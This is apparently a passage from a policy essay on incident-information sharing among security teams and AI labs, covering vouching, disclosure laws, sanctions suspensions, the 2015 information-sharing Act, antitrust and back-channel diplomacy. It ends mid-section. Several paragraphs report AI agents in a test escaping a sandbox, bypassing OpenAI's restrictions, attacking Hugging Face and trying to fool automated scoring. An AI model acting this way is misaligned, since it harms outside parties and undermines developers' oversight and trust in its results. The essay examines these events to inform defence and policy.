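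Meeting these men in person would not have exposed them. They had real names and careers, and a colleague who vouched for them in early 2023 might have had no reason to hesitate. A vouch is a judgement about someone's past, and it goes out of date. A group can ask members to renew their vouches every year and make it easy to report doubts about current members, but both measures depend on someone noticing a change.

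Limiting what each person knows would have helped more. A victim could have given its negotiator a maximum offer without revealing the size of its insurance policy. A corrupt negotiator could still have sold that figure to the gang, but the gang would have learned less about how much more it could get. The case is weak evidence about closed groups because the men got their access through their jobs, but it does show that people who work in incident response are not necessarily on the victims' side.

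### When the law makes a member talk

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They require companies to report a weakness in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it. They also forbid anyone to pass details of an unpublished weakness to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. A Chinese engineer on an international mailing list could therefore legally warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but not the list's other foreign members until the flaw was published.

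Alibaba Cloud was the first prominent company to get into trouble. On 24 November 2021 one of its engineers privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that the foundation maintains and that is built into an enormous number of programs. Responders elsewhere would consider this exemplary. The ministry heard about the flaw from others on 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly. Alibaba Cloud had not written Log4j, so it is debatable whether the two-day deadline applied. Other Chinese companies have probably concluded that it is safer to tell the ministry.

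The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) shows what this does to a network with members in China. Microsoft gives about 100 security companies advance details of flaws in its products so that they can have protection ready for their customers. About a dozen of the companies are Chinese. Microsoft has faced three suspected leaks, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

| Year | What is established | What is only suspected |
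| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Microsoft expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPtech for disclosing sample attack code without permission | Whether the firm meant the code to reach attackers |
| 2021 | Hackers attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers on a large scale before a patch was out | That Chinese partners had leaked the flaws, which press reports say Microsoft investigated |
| 2025 | Hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after some partners had received details | That a partner leaked them |

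Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports the 2012 expulsion and the size of the programme. The programme has so many partners that a leak is likely eventually, even if each one is careful.

The suspicion in 2025 rests on timing. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that attacks began on 7 July. The first patch came out on 8 July, so the attackers can't have learned about the flaw from it. But a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, and somebody else could have found it independently, as the Graz team did with Meltdown. Microsoft linked one of the attacking groups to China with only "moderate confidence", and confirming that link would not show where the group got its information.

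In July 2025, without settling the question, Microsoft restricted access for partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, a spokesman told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, Bloomberg Tax, 2025). According to Windows Central, those partners now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, instead of sample attack code. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, stresses that China routinely exploits flaws in Microsoft's products.

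The new test seems fairer than an accusation would have been. It is based on what the law requires of a partner, so Microsoft doesn't have to prove that anyone leaked, and a company that obeys its own government isn't necessarily dishonest. An honest person can also unknowingly do harm, like a diplomatic messenger whose government uses him to deceive a rival. The drawback is that the Chinese security firms' customers get protection later, even though criminals attack them too.

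China wrote its vulnerability disclosure rules for software and network equipment, and it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks of AI models. If they do, a Chinese lab that found a jailbreak in its own model would have two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The lab could not tell the American members of a trust network until the jailbreak was public.

### FIRST suspends its own members

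In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which limits the American technology that others can supply to them without a licence. FIRST, which is incorporated in North Carolina, suspended Huawei on legal advice that September, after further changes to the export rules. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that Huawei lost access to FIRST's special interest groups and to an automated platform for sharing information on malware. TechNode (2019) warned that this could put many of Huawei's users at risk.

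In its annual report, FIRST (2020) said that export restrictions and sanctions had forced it to suspend "teams in good standing". It did not accuse Huawei of misusing anything. It was also hard to know exactly what the law required. IEEE (2019), the engineers' professional association, issued guidance on what people from Huawei could still do in its activities and replaced that guidance eleven days later.

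The next suspensions followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 25 March 2022, FIRST announced that it was suspending its Russian and Belarusian members because of sanctions while it worked out whether it could keep sharing information with them, according to Sophos' *Russia-Ukraine war* (2022). TF-CSIRT, a separate European network, lists Russia's RU-CERT as suspended from 28 February, four days after the invasion. RU-CERT was still listed as suspended in August 2026, with no reason given.

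The Russian security company Kaspersky (2022) protested that its suspension called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question, and appealed for impartiality. People without Kaspersky's obvious interest make the same case. FIRST's executive director said in 2019 that everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions on incident responders. Under the UN's voluntary norms for state behaviour, governments should not attack each other's response teams or use them for attacks, and UN guidance from 2021 adds that governments should not politicise them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K*.

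In 2011, for example, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. They made a false certificate for Google, which let them read people's email. Droz (2022), in *Global Incident Response*, recounts that the affair came to light when an internet user in Iran asked publicly why the Chrome browser was showing a warning about Gmail. Germany's response team noticed the post and told its Dutch counterpart, which then worked with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and others, mostly without contracts. Nearly all the victims were in Iran, and they were the only people the responders left out, because sanctions made it legally risky to talk to them. Droz had direct experience of this problem, having chaired FIRST during the year it suspended Huawei.

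The DigiNotar case also supports the other side. Droz thinks the intruder probably worked for the Iranian state, though nobody has proved it. If he is right, it would have been unwise to confide in Iran's official response team. UNIDIR's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) explains that national teams work under a government mandate. Private firms can be close to the state too. Brookings describes Positive Technologies, a Russian company that plays a key part in the country's national system for responding to cyber threats while also helping its intelligence services. Uren's *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (2025) discusses research suggesting that Russian security firms have made record profits by siding with their government since 2022.

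Financial regulators faced the same choice. When the Egmont Group, a network through which national financial intelligence units share information, suspended Russia's unit, Ukraine's unit welcomed the decision because Russia could no longer use other countries' intelligence to support its aggression (State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine's *Historical crucial decision*). The risk of such misuse is a good reason to stop telling a hostile state about unpatched flaws or how defenders track its hackers, but a poor reason not to tell a hospital in that country that criminals have broken into its systems.

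FIRST has grown from 492 teams in 2019 to more than 820, according to SecurityBrief UK, so the suspensions haven't driven most members away. But a membership count can't show whether teams separated by sanctions still respond to each other.

### Which remedy suits which failure

Smaller groups help against impostors because members are more likely to know each other. But XZ Utils had only two maintainers, and one of them was the attacker. A group has to be small enough for people to know each other and large enough for a second person to check important work. Keeping a group small does not protect it from state pressure, since one member with a legal duty to report is enough to give the state its information.

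Staged disclosure, in which members get sensitive details only when they need them, works against all kinds of leak because it doesn't depend on knowing who is disloyal. Collin had limited access in a similar way. Writing as Larhzu, he says only he could reach the project's main website and its own code repositories, while Tan had access only to what the project hosted on GitHub. The backdoor still got into two releases, but Collin could start repairs from the systems Tan couldn't reach. The drawback of staged disclosure is that partners who learn about a flaw on the day of the patch have no time to prepare, and an attacker may already be using it.

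Holding members responsible for the people they vouch for works best when the voucher could have known better. It would do little about a government's demands, and in the XZ case it would have punished Collin, whom the attacker had deceived. GitHub did something similar when it suspended his account along with Tan's, and it restored his only on 2 April, four days after Freund's announcement. Until then, the person who knew the code best was without one of his main tools for fixing it. A group could instead ask the voucher to explain what they had checked, and penalise only carelessness or concealment.

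A network can suspend a member without cutting off all contact. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, suspended Russia's membership but held it to its obligations under those rules, according to Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*. A response network could similarly withdraw a team's access to mailing lists and unpublished flaws but keep a named contact and a working phone number. If agents from a suspended Chinese lab had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators could have asked that contact whether a server belonged to the lab. The question would reveal very little, and a false answer would leave the investigators no worse informed if they checked it against other evidence.

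Sanctions may forbid even that conversation, depending on who the other party is. FIRST said in 2019 that it would work with Huawei and the US export-control agency on the company's participation, but by then Huawei had already lost its access. A network would do better to get legal advice, and a licence if it needs one, before it needs to have the conversation.

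## Legal protection, mandatory reporting and public accountability

Two American companies' lawyers might stop them from sharing information about an attack, though sanctions seldom do. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the risks a company faced before 2015 if it reported a weakness in its systems. The company might reveal trade secrets to competitors, attract antitrust investigators or face a shareholder lawsuit. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition, so private contact between them can look suspicious. A regulator might also punish the company for what it had admitted, and the company might lose legal privilege, which lets it keep its lawyers' advice, and some of the work they supervise, out of court.

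The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced all of these risks. It protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators", which describe a threat, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop one. Before sharing an indicator, a company must take out personal details that it knows have nothing to do with the threat. The U.S. Code deals with the risks as follows:

| Risk | What the Act provides | Where the protection stops |
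| --- | --- | --- |
| Antitrust claims | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other investigate or contain a threat | Price-fixing, boycotts and swapping customer lists or competitive plans stay illegal |
| Lawsuits over the sharing | Courts must dismiss them promptly | The company must have followed the Act's rules, and victims can still sue over the attack itself |
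| Regulatory penalties | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | It may inform new cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use it against certain crimes |
| Loss of privilege | Giving information to the federal government does not waive it | The clause doesn't mention information given to another company |
| Public release | Freedom-of-information laws don't apply | Whistleblowers keep their legal protection |

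The limit on privilege is awkward for a trust network because the network mostly passes information between companies. If an engineer sends a friend at a rival company a report that lawyers commissioned, someone suing the engineer's company might later be able to obtain it. Sending only the server names would be safer. Receiving a warning carries less risk, because the Act doesn't require the recipient to act on it.

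### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. The bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After another gap of a few days, a spending law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September and covered the earlier lapse retroactively, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. The retroactive cover helped companies that had risked sharing information in October 2025, but it came too late for engineers who had held back because their lawyers advised against it.

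A stopgap law then moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026, so the Act was still in force on 5 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill.

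Most of the opposition to a long renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA) comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will accept one only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His anger is mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same acronym. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

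The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) warned that threat information sharing between companies might collapse without the Act. A second article from CNAS (2026) reported that it only slowed during the first lapse. The security chief of Health-ISAC, the health industry's information-sharing body, found companies less willing to tell the federal government about threats, and the government seemed to be sending less back. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance said companies were consulting lawyers more before sharing anything. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for sharing threat intelligence, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

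These are impressions rather than counts, and Daniel, for one, wants the Act renewed. The first lapse also coincided with the shutdown, which alone could explain why officials sent out less. The pattern is still plausible, because people who already trust each other probably carried on, while a company new to sharing would have had to ask its lawyers first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) also points out that the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

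### The bodies between companies and government

A trust network needs a way to reach officials, and three kinds of public or semi-public body have provided one in the United States. Each ISAC collects warnings from one industry and passes them on. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brings companies and officials together to plan for and respond to attacks. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let officials and industry representatives confer without the open-meeting rules that usually apply to federal advisory committees.

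The Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC in March 2025. Federal funding for the ISAC that serves state and local governments ended on 30 September, the day the Act lapsed. Companies can still speak to officials one at a time, but joint discussions of shared weaknesses have probably become harder to arrange. Daniel also told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it lists. He blamed staff and budget cuts. Renewing the Act would not fix this, because it protects people who send warnings to the government but doesn't fund the staff who read them.

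### Does AI safety information count?

The 2015 Act does not mention artificial intelligence. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) interprets the Act as covering AI-related information only if it fits the existing definitions. The playbook is the Collaborative's guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. According to GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, it leaves out AI safety topics such as risks to human life.

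Much therefore depends on the definitions in the U.S. Code (2018). A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the information on it. Only breaking a consumer service's terms of use does not count. A security control is a measure that protects a system or its information against such unauthorised efforts.

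The table applies these definitions to cases that an AI network might handle. The answers are inferences from the wording, not court rulings.

| Information | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Server names and stolen credentials from a break-in | Yes |
| A trick that makes a model reveal another user's data | Yes, as a way past a security control |
| A trick that makes a model explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful, because the safeguard protects the public and not the computer system |
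| Fake accounts used to copy a model's abilities | Disputed, partly because of the exception for terms of use |
| A model misleading its testers without attacking any system | Probably not |
| A plan by two companies to delay their next models | Almost certainly not |

Hugging Face's list of suspicious servers in July 2026 falls in the first row of the table, so antitrust law was a poor reason not to send it to security staff at the AI companies. It is less certain whether the warning that might have helped OpenAI in June would qualify. A counterpart's account of agents breaking out of a sandbox probably would, but a finding that a model cheats on tests might not.

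The fourth row concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Daniel thinks the 2015 definitions could stretch to much of what AI companies need, but would like Congress to add distillation explicitly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* goes further, arguing that the 2015 Act does not cover today's AI risks. Its authors have an interest in finding a gap, because they developed a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend. Judging by the table, the gap seems real but smaller than they imply.

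### Sharing findings and agreeing to pause

Where the 2015 Act doesn't apply, ordinary antitrust law does, and it treats sharing a finding very differently from agreeing to slow down. Courts judge many kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits, but they condemn some agreements "per se", without considering any justification. According to an article in Just Security, the law presumably already allows some sharing about AI security risks. But if rivals agree to hold back their models, they restrict what customers can buy, and a court might treat that as a per se violation. Even under the rule of reason, courts have not been receptive to public safety arguments.

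Companies also find it hard to learn quickly whether antitrust law allows them to share information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They have since jointly asked what new guidance should cover, including information sharing. Either agency will review a specific plan on request, but this often takes months. In 2014 both agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A similar statement on AI would help, though it would not bind private plaintiffs or state courts.

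The best evidence that these fears affect AI companies is testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, quoted by Just Security. He said antitrust worries had made the Forum's members cautious about discussing even the detection of distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. Employees of AI companies also say privately that lawyers are a main reason the companies don't cooperate more. Some may blame lawyers to avoid admitting that they don't want to help a rival, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries play a part. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

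Pauses have become the most heated part of that debate. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

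The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause that makes the public safer could also protect the companies already in front. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law can tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. A trust network for incidents doesn't have to wait for the answer. It could ask members to stop one test run that is attacking somebody, and forbid any discussion of release dates. Still, I'd guess the lawsuit will make lawyers nervous about every call between the four companies.

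Four members of Congress from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable an AI system, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. It would protect coordinated delays as well as information sharing.

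It also contains safeguards against abuse:

- A company must prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.
- It must have internal controls that limit other uses of what it learns.
- It must notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay.
- A court can stop even well-meant conduct that is likely to make the risks worse.

The first safeguard makes the bill's protection weaker than that of the 2015 Act, which requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over information sharing. A company relying on the bill would have to defend itself in court and show that it had no other purpose. That requirement is sensible for a six-month delay, from which the company might also profit, but it may leave a cautious lawyer almost as worried as before about sending an urgent warning about a rogue agent.

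### Would the breach have to be reported?

Incident reporting laws are meant to inform the authorities even when a company would rather stay silent. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested that definition on the Hugging Face breach. Three of its four categories require actual harm such as bodily injury, so they do not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and all of its elements must be present:

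| Element | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information | They may simply have used every means available, and early reports didn't show whether they hid it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | The test called for attacks in a closed environment, not on a real company | The test did set out to elicit hacking |
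| It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The agents carried out a real attack without instructions | Nobody was hurt, the financial harm was limited, and most improvements in AI add some risk |

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July before the fuller accounts appeared, consider the second element arguably met and the third the hardest to satisfy. Wijk and colleagues later found that many agents hoped to fool the automatic scoring. This strengthens the case for deception, though a court might not regard a scoring program as one of the developer's "controls". The finding doesn't help show that the third element was met, so the breach probably still falls outside the definition.

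Only California's law was in force at the time. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says California allows 15 days for a report, while New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, when the Illinois law also takes effect. If California's deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, but it told the public on 21 July. The state report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. A legal duty would have mattered much more if OpenAI had decided to say nothing.

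### Voluntary candour and the public's right to know

The Frontier Model Forum fears that reporting duties will discourage sharing, and it wants deadlines that leave time to find the cause of an incident. Arnold and Llerena reply that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that explain themselves attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They list questions OpenAI did not have to answer about a breach, such as how the company detected it, how soon it warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

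OpenAI later answered many of these questions voluntarily, and some of the answers were embarrassing. This counts in favour of relying on voluntary disclosure. But the outside researchers did not check its account of the detection and investigation, which were the points most relevant to its competence.

The two sides partly agree. Arnold and Llerena accept that a report should not get in the way of containing an incident. They suggest a brief notice first and a full account later, with confidentiality for trade secrets and the option of combining several companies' reports anonymously. But they reject a definition of a reportable incident so narrow that the authorities hear only about disasters they would have noticed anyway. They want the theft of a model or a loss of control to count even if nobody has been harmed, and they want regulators to have the power to update the list of what counts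 and to investigate.

The 2015 Act shows one way to keep the two channels separate. It leaves reporting duties under other laws intact, but stops regulators from using what companies share under it against their lawful activities. An AI law could do the same by basing the duty to report on the event. A company would then have to report a serious escape whether or not it had warned a competitor, so it could not avoid reporting by withholding the warning. This would not entirely satisfy the Forum, because a message to a competitor could still prove when the company knew about the escape.

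Mandatory reports also partly address the fear that closed industry groups serve their own members. SpaceXAI and smaller developers don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither they nor the public can see what its members tell each other. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to pass warnings to vulnerable companies, and auditors from outside the industry to examine serious incidents. They also find it odd that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, since a state agency can do little by itself about a threat to national security.

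### Investigations that could discourage candour

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

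We can only infer how these cases will affect sharing. The 2015 Act limits how officials can use information that a company gives them under it, but it probably doesn't stop them from demanding the company's own records of the same event. If an OpenAI responder had written to a counterpart at Anthropic on 28 June that agents had improvised a message board and that the test was still running, Anthropic could have checked its own systems for the same thing. But in California's lawsuit, that message would be evidence that OpenAI had foreseen the danger. Lawyers worried about creating such evidence will tell staff to phone instead of writing, or to say nothing. Phone calls still pass on the warning but leave no record for anyone who later has to work out what went wrong.

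The threat of lawsuits can encourage companies to share information about an incident, as well as deter them. A company that warned others promptly can cite this in its defence, and one that expects investigators to find the facts eventually has less reason to hide them. The deterrent effect seems likely to dominate in the first hours of an incident, when nobody yet knows who is at fault.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns the military's use of AI, not an incident. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability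 to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In an emergency, responders would need to know whether a company can change or shut down a model running on someone else's machines. After the appeals ruling, a company might hesitate to describe that ability to officials who could treat it as a threat. The company would probably speak more freely to a government contact who has no power to buy from it, investigate it or take it to court.

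## Private messengers and unofficial talks between rival governments

Governments also hesitate to tell each other things that could later be used against them. A leader who offers a rival a concession through the foreign ministry creates a record that opponents at home may find. A back-channel lets the leader make the offer through a trusted messenger and deny it if it fails.

*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines back-channels as officially approved secret negotiations, held alongside the acknowledged talks or instead of them. Back-channel negotiators are usually closer to the leader than regular diplomats are, so they can depart from declared policy and make commitments. People in unofficial (Track 2) talks can't do this, but an unofficial contact can become a back-channel if a leader adopts it. For example, South Africa's justice minister began meeting the imprisoned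 Nelson Mandela in 1985 and only later told President P. W. Botha, who then made the talks official.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Wanis-St. John thinks leaders turn to secret talks because they are unsure about four things. Secrecy helps with each uncertainty at first but can make it worse later.

| What the leader is unsure of | How secrecy helps | How it can backfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
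| The price of starting, since meeting an enemy openly may look like recognising it or dropping a demand | The leader can talk while staying hostile in public | Talking again is so easy that it replaces carrying out what the sides agreed |
| "Spoilers", people who want the talks to fail | They hear of the deal too late to stop it | Their exclusion angers them, and they organise against the deal |
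| What the other side really wants | Both sides can try out ideas that would be unacceptable in public | One side can shop between channels for the better offer |
| Whether the talks will succeed | A failure doesn't embarrass the leader | Nobody has prepared the public for a success |

His evidence comes from the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s. Official negotiations had produced no agreement since 1991 when Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began meeting secretly near Oslo in early 1993. By August they had agreed to recognise each other and had settled a timetable for further talks. They used secret channels for most of the later negotiations. According to a Palestinian negotiator, the Israeli army took a harder line in the next round because it had been excluded from the Oslo talks. Uri Savir, who negotiated for Israel, said the secrecy had detached the negotiators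 from public opinion.

Negotiators in a separate secret channel in Stockholm drafted a framework for a permanent settlement. Yossi Beilin, who led the Israeli side, says he kept the foreign minister informed but not the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. After an Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Rabin in November 1995, neither side thought it could even reveal the draft.

Wanis-St. John blames too much secrecy for part of the later return to violence. One conflict can't establish that, since the opponents would probably have fought open talks too. Pruitt (2008) also warns that heavy use of back-channels can produce flimsy agreements with too narrow a base, but thinks leaders can avoid this by taking the time to build a broad coalition. *Back Channel Negotiations*, by contrast, concludes that secret talks are on balance a good way out. It uses a simple game called Dangerous Waiting,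 in which the threat of hostilities continues until both sides agree to step back.

The disagreement is partly about how urgent the problem is. Suppose a standoff carries a 2 per cent chance of war each week (an invented figure). Ending it ten weeks sooner avoids a risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, which is worth considerable resentment at home. A peace process, however, lasts for years and needs public support throughout. An AI incident that is still spreading is more like the standoff. A lasting agreement on handling such incidents would need support from legislators and companies, whom a secret channel leaves out.

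### Cuba, October 1962

On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was secretly building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. The United States imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The United States had its own nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey. Over the following days, the two governments exchanged messages through several private channels, and the recipients often misjudged who had authorised them.

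| Channel | Message | Had the sender's leader authorised it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgi Bolshakov to Robert Kennedy, before the crisis | The Soviet Union will not send offensive weapons to Cuba | Yes, but it was false |
| Two American journalists to Bolshakov, 23 October | The United States might trade the missiles in Turkey | Apparently not |
| John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov at lunch, 26 October | The missiles leave Cuba and the United States promises not to invade | No |
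| Robert Kennedy to Anatoly Dobrynin, 27 October | An attack may be close, and the missiles in Turkey can go quietly | Yes |

Bolshakov was a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington who often met Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. He had been a useful messenger in June 1962, when he delivered a private appeal from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the president then agreed to withdraw American troops from Thailand. That summer and early autumn he passed on assurances that Khrushchev would send no offensive weapons to Cuba and do nothing disruptive before the November congressional elections. When American aircraft photographed the missile sites, the Kennedys concluded that Moscow had used him to deceive them. Early in November a newspaper columnist described the connection. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Moscow that Robert Kennedy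 must have been behind the article (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry*, 1962).

Dobrynin had given similar assurances. Late on 23 October, Robert Kennedy came to the embassy, visibly upset, and asked whether the ambassador knew about the missiles. Dobrynin would not say what his government had told him. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), Kennedy took this to mean that the ambassador had not known, and asked what use a confidential channel was if even he lacked the facts. If Kennedy was right, Dobrynin had given his assurances in good faith, but this did not make them more reliable.

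The same day, two journalists told Bolshakov that Washington might trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that Robert Kennedy probably had them say this without the president's approval. The president had said the day before that he would negotiate over Turkey only after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded the trade, which looked in Washington like a hardening of his position. The article suggests that Bolshakov's report and a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann had encouraged him. Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan later told the Cubans that the Soviet leaders had got the idea from Lippmann, according to Raymond Garthoff's introduction to the Soviet documents in a 1995 bulletin on Cold War history. But Mikoyan was hiding the final deal on Turkey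 from the Cubans, so he might have kept Bolshakov's role from them too.

### A lunch that both sides misread

Scali was a reporter for ABC News, and Feklisov was the KGB's chief in Washington. After their lunch on 26 October, Scali told the State Department that a haggard, worried Feklisov had proposed that the Soviet Union dismantle the bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States promise not to invade Cuba. Feklisov, however, cabled Moscow that Scali was the one frightened of war, and that Scali had wondered aloud whether Castro might offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee.

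Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents* compares the two accounts with Russian intelligence files and finds no sign that Moscow had asked Feklisov to propose anything. The two men may have picked up a formula that the United Nations secretary-general and others had been suggesting since 24 October. A vague letter from Khrushchev arrived the same afternoon and seemed to fit the formula, so Secretary of State Dean Rusk took the lunch conversation for the first concrete Soviet offer. He sent Scali back that evening to say that the United States was interested. Feklisov reported this as a new American proposal, so each government thought the idea had come from the other.

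Moscow learned of all this too late to use it. Feklisov did not send his cable until about midnight. He later said he had been waiting for Dobrynin to sign it, and Dobrynin replied that Feklisov had never needed his signature. The cable reached KGB headquarters on Saturday afternoon, took an hour to decipher, and then sat in the chairman's office for four hours because nobody expected anything important from Feklisov. The Soviet foreign ministry received it about 22 hours after the lunch, after Khrushchev had sent both of his letters.

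President Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. Khrushchev's letter seemed to confirm what Feklisov had said at lunch, but the similarity did not prove that Feklisov was acting on instructions. AI companies could make the same mistake. If a scientist at a Chinese laboratory privately suggested that both sides suspend a test, and an official statement used similar words the next day, an American company might wrongly assume that Beijing had sent the scientist.

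### The promise about Turkey

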